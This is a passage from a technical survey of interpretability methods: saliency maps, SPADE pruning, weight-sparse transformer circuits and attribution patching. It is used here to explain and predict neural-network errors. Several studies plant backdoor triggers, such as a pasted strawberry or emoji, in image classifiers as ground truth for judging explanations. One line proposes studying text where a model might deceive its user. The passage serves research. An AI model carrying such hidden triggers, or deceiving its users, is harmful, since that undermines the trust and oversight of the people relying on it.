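We usually don't know which pixels caused an error, so a convincing saliency map can still be wrong. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting backdoors. One of their networks usually classified a photo of a red wolf as "goose" when they pasted a strawberry onto it. Because the strawberry is known to cause that error, a good saliency map should highlight it.

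One study tested 16 saliency tools on photos with pasted triggers and compared each map with the trigger's true position. It used an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photo without using the network, as a baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector.

Moakhar and colleagues planted four emoji triggers in a ResNet-50. They scored each saliency map by the chance that it ranks a random pixel inside the emoji above a random pixel outside it, so a random map scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The average score over ten saliency tools and 111 photos rose from 91.01% on the full network to 96.55% with SPADE. Maps from their comparison method, a network with a sparse final layer, scored 91.50%.

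The table shows five of the ten tools. Its last two columns give insertion test scores for ordinary photos without triggers. The test adds pixels to a blank image in the order the map ranks them, and the score is higher if the full network becomes confident sooner. SPADE's faster version made the maps for this test.

| Tool | Trigger test, full network | With SPADE | Insertion test, full network | With fast SPADE |
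|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of small pixel changes | 87.9% | 96.2% | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 90.8% | 99.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Occlusion | 88.3% | 95.4% | 32.8% | 49.0% |
| LIME | 90.7% | 95.5% | 73.2% | 65.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 98.0% | 98.4% | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| Average of all ten | 91.0% | 96.6% | 44.2% | 47.2% |

SPADE improved every tool on the trigger test and eight of the ten on the insertion test. But LIME had by far the best insertion score without SPADE, and SPADE made it worse. The average gain on ordinary photos therefore came from improving weaker tools. Moakhar and colleagues also say it isn't well understood how far the trigger results apply to photos where the evidence for a class is spread out.

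The insertion test does avoid one problem by using the full network to score all the maps. If the pruned copies had scored their own maps, a higher score might have reflected a change in the network rather than a better map. In a similar test by Zhang, where each network scored its own maps, finetuning alone, with no pruning, raised the maps' advantage over random ones from 0.20 to 0.32.

Pruning for the wrong photo makes the maps much worse. In a separate run on 100 photos, the trigger score was 90.1% for the full network, 95.6% after pruning for the photo itself, and 59.3% after pruning for a random photo, which is not far above chance. Sparse weights alone don't improve the maps. An ordinary network with 98% of its weights removed scored 89.4%, against about 91% for a dense one, on the nine tools that both could use.

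Pruning for a different photo with the same emoji gave 69.7%. A pruned copy that mainly kept the mechanism for detecting the emoji should also have worked well for other photos with that emoji. The low score suggests that a pruned copy is specific to its photo in other ways, so it may be a poor guide to how the network handles the trigger in general. Moakhar and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

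### Choosing how much to prune

Moakhar and colleagues chose the share of weights to keep in each layer, one layer at a time. They started with the last layer, tried several shares and fixed the one that gave the best saliency maps before moving back to the previous layer. About 100 photos are enough for this search. The chosen shares then apply to every photo, but they differ between saliency tools.

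They judged which maps were best using planted triggers, so the main test measures the same thing they had tuned for. They also tried a rule that needs no tuning, in which the share of deleted weights rises steadily from zero in the first layer to 99% in the last. On a set of 140 photos, this rule raised the average trigger score from 90.09% to 93.51%, about 60% of the gain from the tuned levels, which reached 95.78%.

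The levels tuned on ImageNet also worked on other data, raising the average score by 8.1 points on photos of celebrities and 11.8 points on photos of food. Again, not every score improved. LIME's fell from 75.6% to 62.4% on the celebrity photos.

Most of the benefit comes from pruning the last layers. ResNet-50 has four main blocks of layers, and deleting 99% of the weights in the last block alone raised the average score from 90.3% to 95.6%, about as much as tuning every layer. Doing the same to any one of the earlier blocks lowered the score to between 57% and 68%. A pruned copy is still much too large to read as a circuit, and Moakhar and colleagues say SPADE isn't designed to reveal one.

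The most accurate version takes about 16.5 minutes per photo on one graphics processor. A faster pruning program takes 23 seconds, or three seconds per photo when it handles 25 at once. The researchers used it to process 21,121 photos in about 120 hours of processor time. It gave no benefit on MobileNet, a much smaller network, where they think accurate pruning is essential.

### Can people use the pictures?

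Moakhar and colleagues also tested the visualizations on 24 volunteers, using 100 photos that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each photo, another saliency tool, Score-CAM, marked the region that mattered most for the right class and the one that mattered most for the network's wrong answer. The researchers used only photos in which the two regions did not overlap.

A volunteer saw the photo, both regions and a visualization of one of the two class neurons, without being told which class the neuron represented. The volunteer then chose the region they thought activated the neuron, or declined to choose.

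| Response | Visualization from the full network | After pruning for the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same region as Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Chose the other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Declined to choose | 22.9% | 12.6% |

A little over half of the 13-point gain came from people answering more often, and the rest came from better answers. Among those who did choose, agreement rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. If that rate had stayed at 73.6% and only the number of answers had risen, the overall figure would have been 64.3%.

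Score-CAM ran on the full network, so the volunteers can't have succeeded just by matching two pictures of the same pruned copy. However, Score-CAM is a saliency tool, and nobody knows which regions of these photos actually determined the network's output. The study therefore measures agreement with Score-CAM, which is weaker evidence than finding a planted emoji.

### A path that ignores the photo

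Three years before SPADE, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) raised a basic objection to pruning for one input in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. They showed that a pruned network can give the same answer as the original while relying on neurons the original didn't use for that input.

They studied methods that look for a mask m that minimizes

the difference between f(x) and f(x; m ⊙ a), with at most κ neurons kept

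where a is the list of all the neurons' activations on photo x. The formula compares only the final outputs. Anything may happen inside the network as long as the answer stays the same.

Pruning can cause problems by switching on neurons that were inactive on the photo, meaning their activation was zero. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 2A − 3B), where A and B are the activations of two earlier neurons and both equal 1. The sum is −1, so the neuron is inactive. If the pruner deletes B, the sum becomes 2 and the neuron switches on. It then sends later layers a signal that the original network never produced for this photo, and the pruned network may depend on that signal to reproduce the original answer.

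To show how bad this can get, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately perverse pruning algorithm:

1. Score each neuron by |activation × slope|, where the slope is how fast the output changes with that neuron's activation. The score estimates how much the output would change without the neuron.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest score, but never one whose score is zero.
3. Recalculate the scores and repeat.

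Inactive neurons score zero, so the second step protects the neurons that should be deleted first. The researchers ran this method on 1,000 ImageNet photos with the VGG-16 network, pruning until 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive on the photo in the original network.

A perverse algorithm proves only that such paths can satisfy the formula, so they also tested an existing method. That method, from Wang, Su and colleagues' *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), multiplies each channel's output by an adjustable number called a gate. All gates start at 1, and 30 training steps on a single photo push as many as possible toward zero while keeping the network's answer. On average, 13.5% of the channels remained.

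When Khakzar and colleagues used this method with the gates starting at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive. The share was larger when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. The gates' starting values, which Wang and colleagues had not discussed, therefore affect whether the path reflects the photo.

The difference is also visible in generated images. Khakzar and colleagues took the path each method found for a photo of figs, kept only the neurons on that path, and generated an image that maximized the network's output. Paths from most of the pruning methods produced images that looked like noise. Wang and colleagues' method did better when its gates started at 1.

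### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues' remedy is to rank neurons by what they contributed in the original network and keep the top few percent. They estimate the contribution in one of two ways. The first is the |activation × slope| score, calculated once on the intact network. The second averages the slope as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, then multiplies this average by the activation:

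contribution = a × average slope between 0 and a

Either way, a neuron with an activation of zero contributes zero, so the method never selects an inactive neuron. For the photo of figs, the selected paths produced an image of figs.

To make a saliency map, they freeze all the other neurons at their actual values for the photo instead of deleting them, so no neuron can switch on because another was deleted. They tested the maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and retraining the network, which should lower its accuracy if those pixels matter. On CIFAR-10, accuracy summed up over several levels of removal was 0.574 with the second formula and 0.741 with the same formula applied directly to pixels, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, a standard tool, scored 0.584, so the new maps were about as good as Grad-CAM's.

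Ranking by contribution is still done one neuron at a time. For the dog on snow with 40 dog cues in the invented wolf-and-dog network, snow contributes 1.8 and each cue only 0.03 in size, so a short list of contributors includes snow and none of the cues. Freezing the cues keeps the score at the correct 0.6, but the list would not show why the network output "dog".

### Does matching every layer solve the problem?

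SPADE's target is stricter than those of the methods Khakzar and colleagues criticized, because each pruned layer has to reproduce the outputs it gave before pruning. If every layer did this exactly, each neuron would receive the same sum as before, and no inactive neuron could become active. This follows from the formula, but Moakhar and colleagues do not report how many inactive neurons become active in their pruned copies.

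In practice the match is only approximate. An inactive neuron whose sum was −0.1 switches on if pruning raises the sum by 0.3. Errors can also build up because SPADE prunes all the layers in parallel. It fits each layer to inputs from the full network, but in the finished copy the earlier layers are pruned too, so they supply slightly different inputs.

Pruning the layers in order would let each one adjust to the output of the pruned layers before it. When Moakhar and colleagues tried this with the fast version, the trigger score averaged 93.2%, compared with 94.3% for parallel pruning, so errors that build up from layer to layer don't seem to be a major problem for finding emoji. The trigger results also show that the copies retain information about the photo, which Khakzar and colleagues' worst paths did not.

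A pruned layer can match the original layer's outputs and still give a misleading explanation. Suppose SPADE may keep only one of the 102 weights in the wolf-and-dog network for the same photo of a dog on snow. It can keep the snow weight and change it from 1.8 to 0.6, which reproduces the full network's score exactly for that photo. No inactive neuron has switched on, but snow now looks like weak evidence of a wolf. In the full network, snow is strong evidence of a wolf, and the dog cues cancel most of it. Cropped versions of the photo with fewer cues would reveal the mismatch, but a single weight can't correct it.

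So layer-by-layer matching probably avoids the worst cases of paths that ignore the input, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights show how the original network weighted the evidence.

### Newer networks and single prompts

The most recent image network that Moakhar and colleagues tested was ConvNeXt-T, from 2022. Its average trigger score on ImageNet rose from 86.9% to 89.6% with SPADE, about half the gain on ResNet-50. With the fast version, it rose to 90.4%, about the same gain as on ResNet-50. They also tested BERT, but pruned only the part that turns its features into a classification. Three of four scores improved slightly and one got slightly worse. They did not test vision transformers or models that generate text.

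A related method in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) prunes channels for a whole set of images before making Grad-CAM maps of them. The paper warns that the pruned network's accuracy on those images is not evidence of its accuracy on new ones, because the same images determined which channels to keep.

For language models, the closest equivalent is to prune for one prompt. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple parts that add up to the original weights. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning for that prediction left six parts, and the probability rose to 0.895 when the model used only those.

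They then applied a harsher test. If the deleted parts don't matter, removing any combination of them, completely or partly, should be safe. But when a program searched for the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When they ran such a search during pruning, 150 parts remained, and the most damaging combination found left the probability at 0.443.

The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they leave out parts that make other words less likely. That omission is serious for someone studying errors, since a wrong answer may come from parts that support it or from weakness in the parts that should have suppressed it. A minimal path is likely to show only the support. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that looks for small subnetworks without such a search. SPADE doesn't use one, and nobody has reported whether its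 pruned copies would pass the test.

Pruning may find a path that the network does use but miss others that lead to the same output. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and this worked for 15 of 16 prompts. For some prompts, though, removing those neurons from the full model left much of the probability intact, because other neurons supported the same word. If the word were a mistake, disabling the neurons found by pruning might not stop the model from repeating it.

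## Training with few weights and predicting where the mechanism breaks

A dense network spreads each decision over many weights, so a pruned copy can easily leave out weights that would have corrected a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent that spreading in small language models by limiting the number of nonzero weights during training. They understood one of the resulting circuits well enough to predict errors before they saw any.

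### How a transformer uses earlier text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols such as brackets, and predicts the next token. The models here are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. In Gao and colleagues' models, the list usually has 2,048 numbers. Each position in the list is called a channel. The list starts with fixed values for that token, called its embedding. Each layer then reads some of the channels and adds its results to them.

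A layer has two parts. One contains ordinary neurons, which work on a single token at a time. The other is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It consists of several heads, and each head does the following for the current token:

1. Calculate a query q from the current token's channels.
2. Calculate a key k and a value v for each token so far.
3. Multiply the query by each key to get a score for that token.
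4. Turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, and add up the values in those proportions.

share of token j = e^(q·kⱼ) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ)

output = Σ (share of token j) × vⱼ

Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 0 and 0. Their shares are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the head mostly copies the first token's value. If the query is zero, all three scores are zero, each token gets a third, and the output is the average of the three values.

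### Training under a limit

The models learned to predict Python code that other language models had written. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number of weights it kept started high and fell over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could come back if a later step made it large enough, so the network could keep rearranging its connections while it learned. In Zhang's pruned vision transformers, whose circuits did not shrink, the dense network had already organized its connections before pruning began.

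Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. They left one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, so that the few weights elsewhere did not have to store these simple facts.

Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Gao and colleagues could shrink the circuits and improve the predictions by making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which left more possible positions for those connections. Longer training also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

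### Learning which nodes a task needs

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For example, it has to decide whether a loop needs "in" or a colon next, depending on whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop. For each task, a program then searched for a small set of nodes that could do it alone:

1. Give every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. Keep the node if its number is above zero, and otherwise apply mean ablation, with averages from the training text.
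2. Run the task with this mask, and adjust the numbers to minimize the task loss plus a fixed cost for every node kept.
3. Find the number of nodes at which the task loss reaches 0.15.

In step 2, a node is either in or out, so a tiny change to its number usually has no effect that would show whether to raise or lower it. The program therefore calculates the adjustments as if each node faded in gradually, although it still switches nodes fully on or off when it runs the task.

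The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Pruning to that loss can therefore remove many nodes that make the full model slightly more accurate. The target also measures right answers instead of agreement with the full model, so as in Zhang's test with correct labels, the circuits may not show the mistakes a model makes on the task's own examples. Someone looking for failures has to use the mechanism to predict what would happen on other inputs, then test those inputs on the full model.

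A sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss were equally good at predicting code in general, but the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges. The ratio stayed about the same when the researchers changed the target of 0.15.

They tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it can still do the task when every other node is frozen at its average, which the search guarantees up to the target loss. It is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's nodes are frozen. Freezing those few nodes severely damaged the model's performance. However, a 2026 replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that such circuits don't match what the model does. The section "Checking that the sparse part speaks for the whole network" discusses this evidence.

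### Closing a quotation

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark and set two channels. One channel is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
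2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it picks out the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

This is close to the rule a programmer would write. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the mechanism without choosing the task first. That would help a lot when searching for unknown failures, but they don't expect the other two circuits they read could be found this way.

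### Counting brackets by taking an average

Another task is to close a list of numbers. A flat list such as [5, 3, 11] needs one closing bracket, while a nested list, which has another list inside it, needs two at the end. A reliable method would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The model does something simpler:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket sets three channels, which together act as an open-bracket signal.
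2. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it takes a plain average of the signal over all the text so far. It writes the average to a channel that represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The third step works because this head has a fixed extra score, called an attention sink, that takes a share of the attention alongside the tokens. The sink has no value to copy, so the head outputs almost nothing when the sink gets most of the attention. For example, suppose there is only one token to attend to, its score is 100 times the average, and the sink's score is 15. With an average of 0.10, the token's score is 10 and its share is 1/(1 + e⁵) = 0.7%. With an average of 0.20, its score is 20 and its share is 99.3%. The head therefore acts as a switch that turns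 on as the average passes 0.15, where the token and the sink get equal shares.

In the next example, each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is again 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | The circuit's reading | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested | Yes |
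| The same nested list, made longer | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Flat | No |
| The flat list after a five-token comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Nested | No |

The first two rows show why the model could learn this method. As long as lists have similar lengths and little comes before them, an average separates flat from nested lists as well as a count does. The last two rows give predicted failures and the direction of each error. With two opening brackets, the circuit should start to misread a nested list at 14 tokens, since 2/13 is just above 0.15 and 2/14 is just below it.

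### The predictions hold in the full model

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full model, with no nodes removed. In one test, they put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket on the line above a flat list. Python ignores comments, so the bracket should have made no difference, but the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

In the other test, Gao and colleagues made a nested list longer, up to about 70 elements. As the list grew, the model became less likely to close it correctly, until the single bracket became the more likely output. The activation of the channel that represents nesting fell from roughly 0.275 to roughly 0.10, and the probability of the right answer fell with it, as expected if dilution of the average causes the error.

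So the predicted failures were real, unlike the false alarm about the ordinary dog on snow in the invented wolf-and-dog network. Predicting them also required knowing the exact calculation, in which the channel holds an average and the next step compares it with a fixed threshold. The label "nesting depth" is reasonable for the channel, but it doesn't show that a long list would lower the activation.

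Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This is encouraging, because reading a sparse model led to a real fault in dense ones. It does not establish that the dense models also take an average. Small models may be bad at long lists in general, and Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to have trouble with the same tokens, to about the same degree as two dense models with different random starting weights.

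Further tests could separate the two explanations. If averaging causes the errors, a model should handle long flat lists correctly, because dilution pushes the average further below the threshold. It should also handle a nested list of any length that opens a new inner list every five tokens, since the average stays near 0.20. If the cause is general difficulty with long inputs, the model should make errors in both cases. The paper does not report these tests on either kind of model.

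The circuit as described has another weakness that may matter more in ordinary code. It counts opening brackets but does not subtract closing ones. Several properly closed lists earlier in a file should therefore cause the same error as stray brackets in a comment. Some part of the model outside the simplified circuit may prevent this, but anyone with the published model could test it.

### How much work it takes to read a circuit

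The simplified bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but in the model its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add another 1,217 edges.

Gao and colleagues removed some of these parts by hand because they seemed to duplicate or amplify others, then rescaled what was left to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition. To check one such step, they replaced layer 3's contribution to the nesting channel with a multiple of what layer 2 had already written there. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. So amplification explains most, but not all, of layer 3's effect on that channel.

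They read the circuits for three of the 20 tasks this way, and chose those three because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. When the program creates the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and retrieve the type.

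This circuit also shows why the choice of ablation matters. A common alternative to mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its activation on a matching prompt that has a different answer. In this task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap leaves information about the name unchanged. The search would then miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, which the model needs to do the task.

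For harder tasks, many nodes still had several meanings, though fewer than in dense models. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the work that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

### Why nobody trains large models this way

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. The fast circuits in modern AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they can't save work by skipping zeros when the nonzero weights are scattered across large matrices, as they are here. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other circuits together.

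Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect scattered weights to ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists both problems as unsolved.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) mentions reports of up to 34 million interpretable features in a Claude model from 2024. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' typical model has 2,048 channels. They suspect that much wider models might be able to give more concepts their own node.

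### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Even if large models have to be dense, a sparse model could be a useful guide to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with "bridges". The bridge before each attention part and each neuron part has one matrix that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that translates them back.

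Training minimizes the sum of four kinds of error:

- the sparse model's ordinary errors in predicting code,
- the difference between the translated activations and the real ones, in both directions,
- the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one,
- the same difference for a hybrid that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

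The hybrids matter because two models can give the same answers through unrelated calculations. If a calculation can start in one model and finish in the other, switching at any layer, the two must represent similar information at similar stages. With L places to switch, there are about 2ᴸ possible hybrids, so the researchers trained only on those that switch once.

They tried the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. For the quotation task, they found a channel in the sparse circuit that represented the type of mark. They gave the dense model a piece of text that opened with a double mark, and changed its activations by

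s × (channel's activation for a single mark − its activation for a double mark) × the bridge's translation of that channel

where s runs from 0, for no change, to 1. As s increased, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The second task was to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

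These experiments deliberately cause an error in the dense model, using a feature found in the sparse one. They are evidence that the dense model represents and uses the feature. To predict a natural failure, a researcher would also need to know how the dense model calculates the feature, which the experiments don't test. Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary. For large models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of text, such as text where a model might deceive its user, instead of trying to explain everything the dense model does.

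### What a single weight is for

Circuits answer questions about a task that someone has already chosen. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* starts from the weights instead, and asks of each one when it matters. The procedure is automatic:

1. Set one weight to zero, and find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short rules that might describe them, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
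3. For each rule, remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and measure how much of the damage this avoids.
4. Do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not hold.

The measure in step 3 is

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule holds gives a loss of 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only everywhere else gives 2.009, recovery there is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds in no more than half of all places.

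The earlier figures from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* count only weights whose rules pass reliably on ten new pieces of text. With a single new piece, the rates are much higher:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new piece of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
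| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

The rules can be more detailed than a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in the code model appeared to detect numbers, and the procedure found separate rules for its nine nonzero input weights, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits. Those rules would be more useful than the label "detects numbers" for finding inputs that the neuron handles badly.

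The method has gaps as a way to predict failures, though. It shows when a weight matters but not what the weight helps to calculate. The rules use only a token and its near neighbours, so they could identify a weight that responds to opening brackets without revealing that a later layer averages the result over the whole text. The ten new pieces of text came from the same source as the first, so nobody knows whether the rules still hold after a distribution shift.

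### Few active neurons instead of few weights

In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the project's researchers writes that the best thing about sparse weights is that they guarantee few connections between features. The researcher calls the expense of training such models a "terrible cost", and other researchers have looked for designs that avoid it.

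*Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, limits the number of active neurons and leaves the weights dense. Each of the model's five layers has 8,192 neurons, but for every token the model keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero. The model was trained on short children's stories.

A language model described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. The accuracy of these predictions measures how readable the neurons are. It was 86.6% for the Sparse Transformer, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

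The researchers also trained 35 versions with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and found that the loss roughly follows

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width relative to the number of channels and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. If the same trade-off holds in larger models, this kind of sparsity would be far cheaper than sparse weights, but the formula comes from tiny models trained on very simple text.

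Another experiment showed that a dense network goes wrong by mixing many roles in each neuron. The researchers trained a small dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy what one of the sparse layers did. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

Given the start of a story in which Jack is hungry and looks for something, the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%, and a circuit of 11 neurons is enough to reproduce nearly all of that. One of the neurons represents hunger. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. This confirms the neuron's role in one sentence but, unlike the bracket circuit, doesn't predict when the model will get a sentence wrong without any intervention.

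### Attempts at larger models

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) described a design that takes about as much compute to run as a dense model. Each layer has 768 small blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses 38 of them for each token. Each expert writes to one channel of its own, whereas in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model every expert adds to all the channels, so their results overlap.

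After training on 10 billion tokens, the new design had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.452 for a dense model that does the same amount of calculation per token. However, it stores 274 million weights instead of the dense model's 104 million, and an ordinary mixture of experts reached a loss of 2.22 with only slightly more calculation. Making channels readable therefore still reduces efficiency, but much less than making weights sparse does. The new design scored 0.523 on a test of how well descriptions of channels fit new text, compared with 0.375 for the dense model and 0.268 for the ordinary mixture.

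Mankash and colleagues used the channels to create an error. They copied the values of seven channels from the prompt "A right angle is 90" to the prompt "A rectangle has four", which changed the model's prediction from "sides" to "degrees". Like the bridge experiments, this shows that someone can control a feature after finding it. The design guarantees separate channels only within one layer, so attention and later layers can mix them again.

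Sparse training can also start from a finished model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained models of up to 7 billion weights. They left the weights dense but made the links between tokens sparse, so that each attention head takes information from very few earlier tokens. Training minimized the expected number of links while holding the loss at or below a chosen limit. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. On some tasks, the circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. These smaller circuits describe the retrained model, so anyone who uses one to predict an error still has to test the prediction on the original.

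Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights. They replace each dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

Information now passes through a set of intermediate units between A and B. Each unit reads from a few channels and writes to a few, so researchers can ablate it like any other node. When Yan and colleagues inserted such units into all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the small errors added up and the loss rose to 3.90. Retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens of training text instead of 21 million.

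The two approaches gave circuits of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparsely trained model's circuit did little or no harm, so those circuits failed the test of necessity. That model kept about a third of its weights, many more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, which may be part of the reason. Yan and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

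The method replaces a dense matrix with two sparse ones, which can't reproduce it exactly. The standard version uses sample text to keep the error small on typical inputs. Another version uses no text and tries to match all parts of the matrix equally well. With 75% fewer nonzero weights, the version without text had a relative error in the matrix of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard version, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone looking for failures on rare inputs may still prefer it, because the standard version is least accurate in the directions that typical text seldom uses.

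## Tracing known failures in existing language models

Most language models in use are dense, and researchers who want to explain their errors can't retrain them to use few weights. They can still search a trained model for the few nodes and edges that determine a particular answer. To do this, they run the model on two nearly identical prompts that require different answers, then copy activations from one run into the other to see which ones change the output.

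### Swapping activations between two prompts

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the altered prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The basic method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt, but replace one activation with the stored one.
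3. Measure how much this raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

effect = lead of "Mary" with the activation replaced − lead of "Mary" without the replacement

In GPT-2 Small, the information about who gives the bag stays at the second mention of the name until layers 7 and 8, then moves to the last word of the prompt. The experiment doesn't show how the model predicts that the next word should be a name, because that is true of both prompts. For the same reason, the method can miss a fault that affects both prompts equally.

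Activation patching needs a new run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (original activation − altered activation) × slope

The slope is how fast the lead changes with that activation in the altered run. If a neuron's activation is 3 in the original run and 1 in the altered run, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slopes for the whole model. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every token. Researchers then keep the nodes or edges with the largest estimated effects as the circuit.

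The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be badly wrong when a mechanism has a threshold. In the invented numbers for the bracket-counting head, the head's attention to the token rose from 0.7% to 99.3% as the average rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Suppose the altered prompt has an average of 0.10, the original has 0.20, and we measure that attention directly. Activation patching finds a rise of about 99 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at 0.10, with a slope of 0.66, so attribution patching estimates a rise of 0.10 × 0.66 = 0.066, or less than 7 points. The search might then leave out the node that determines the answer.

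Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how the slope itself changes:

corrected estimate = change × slope + ½ × change² × curvature

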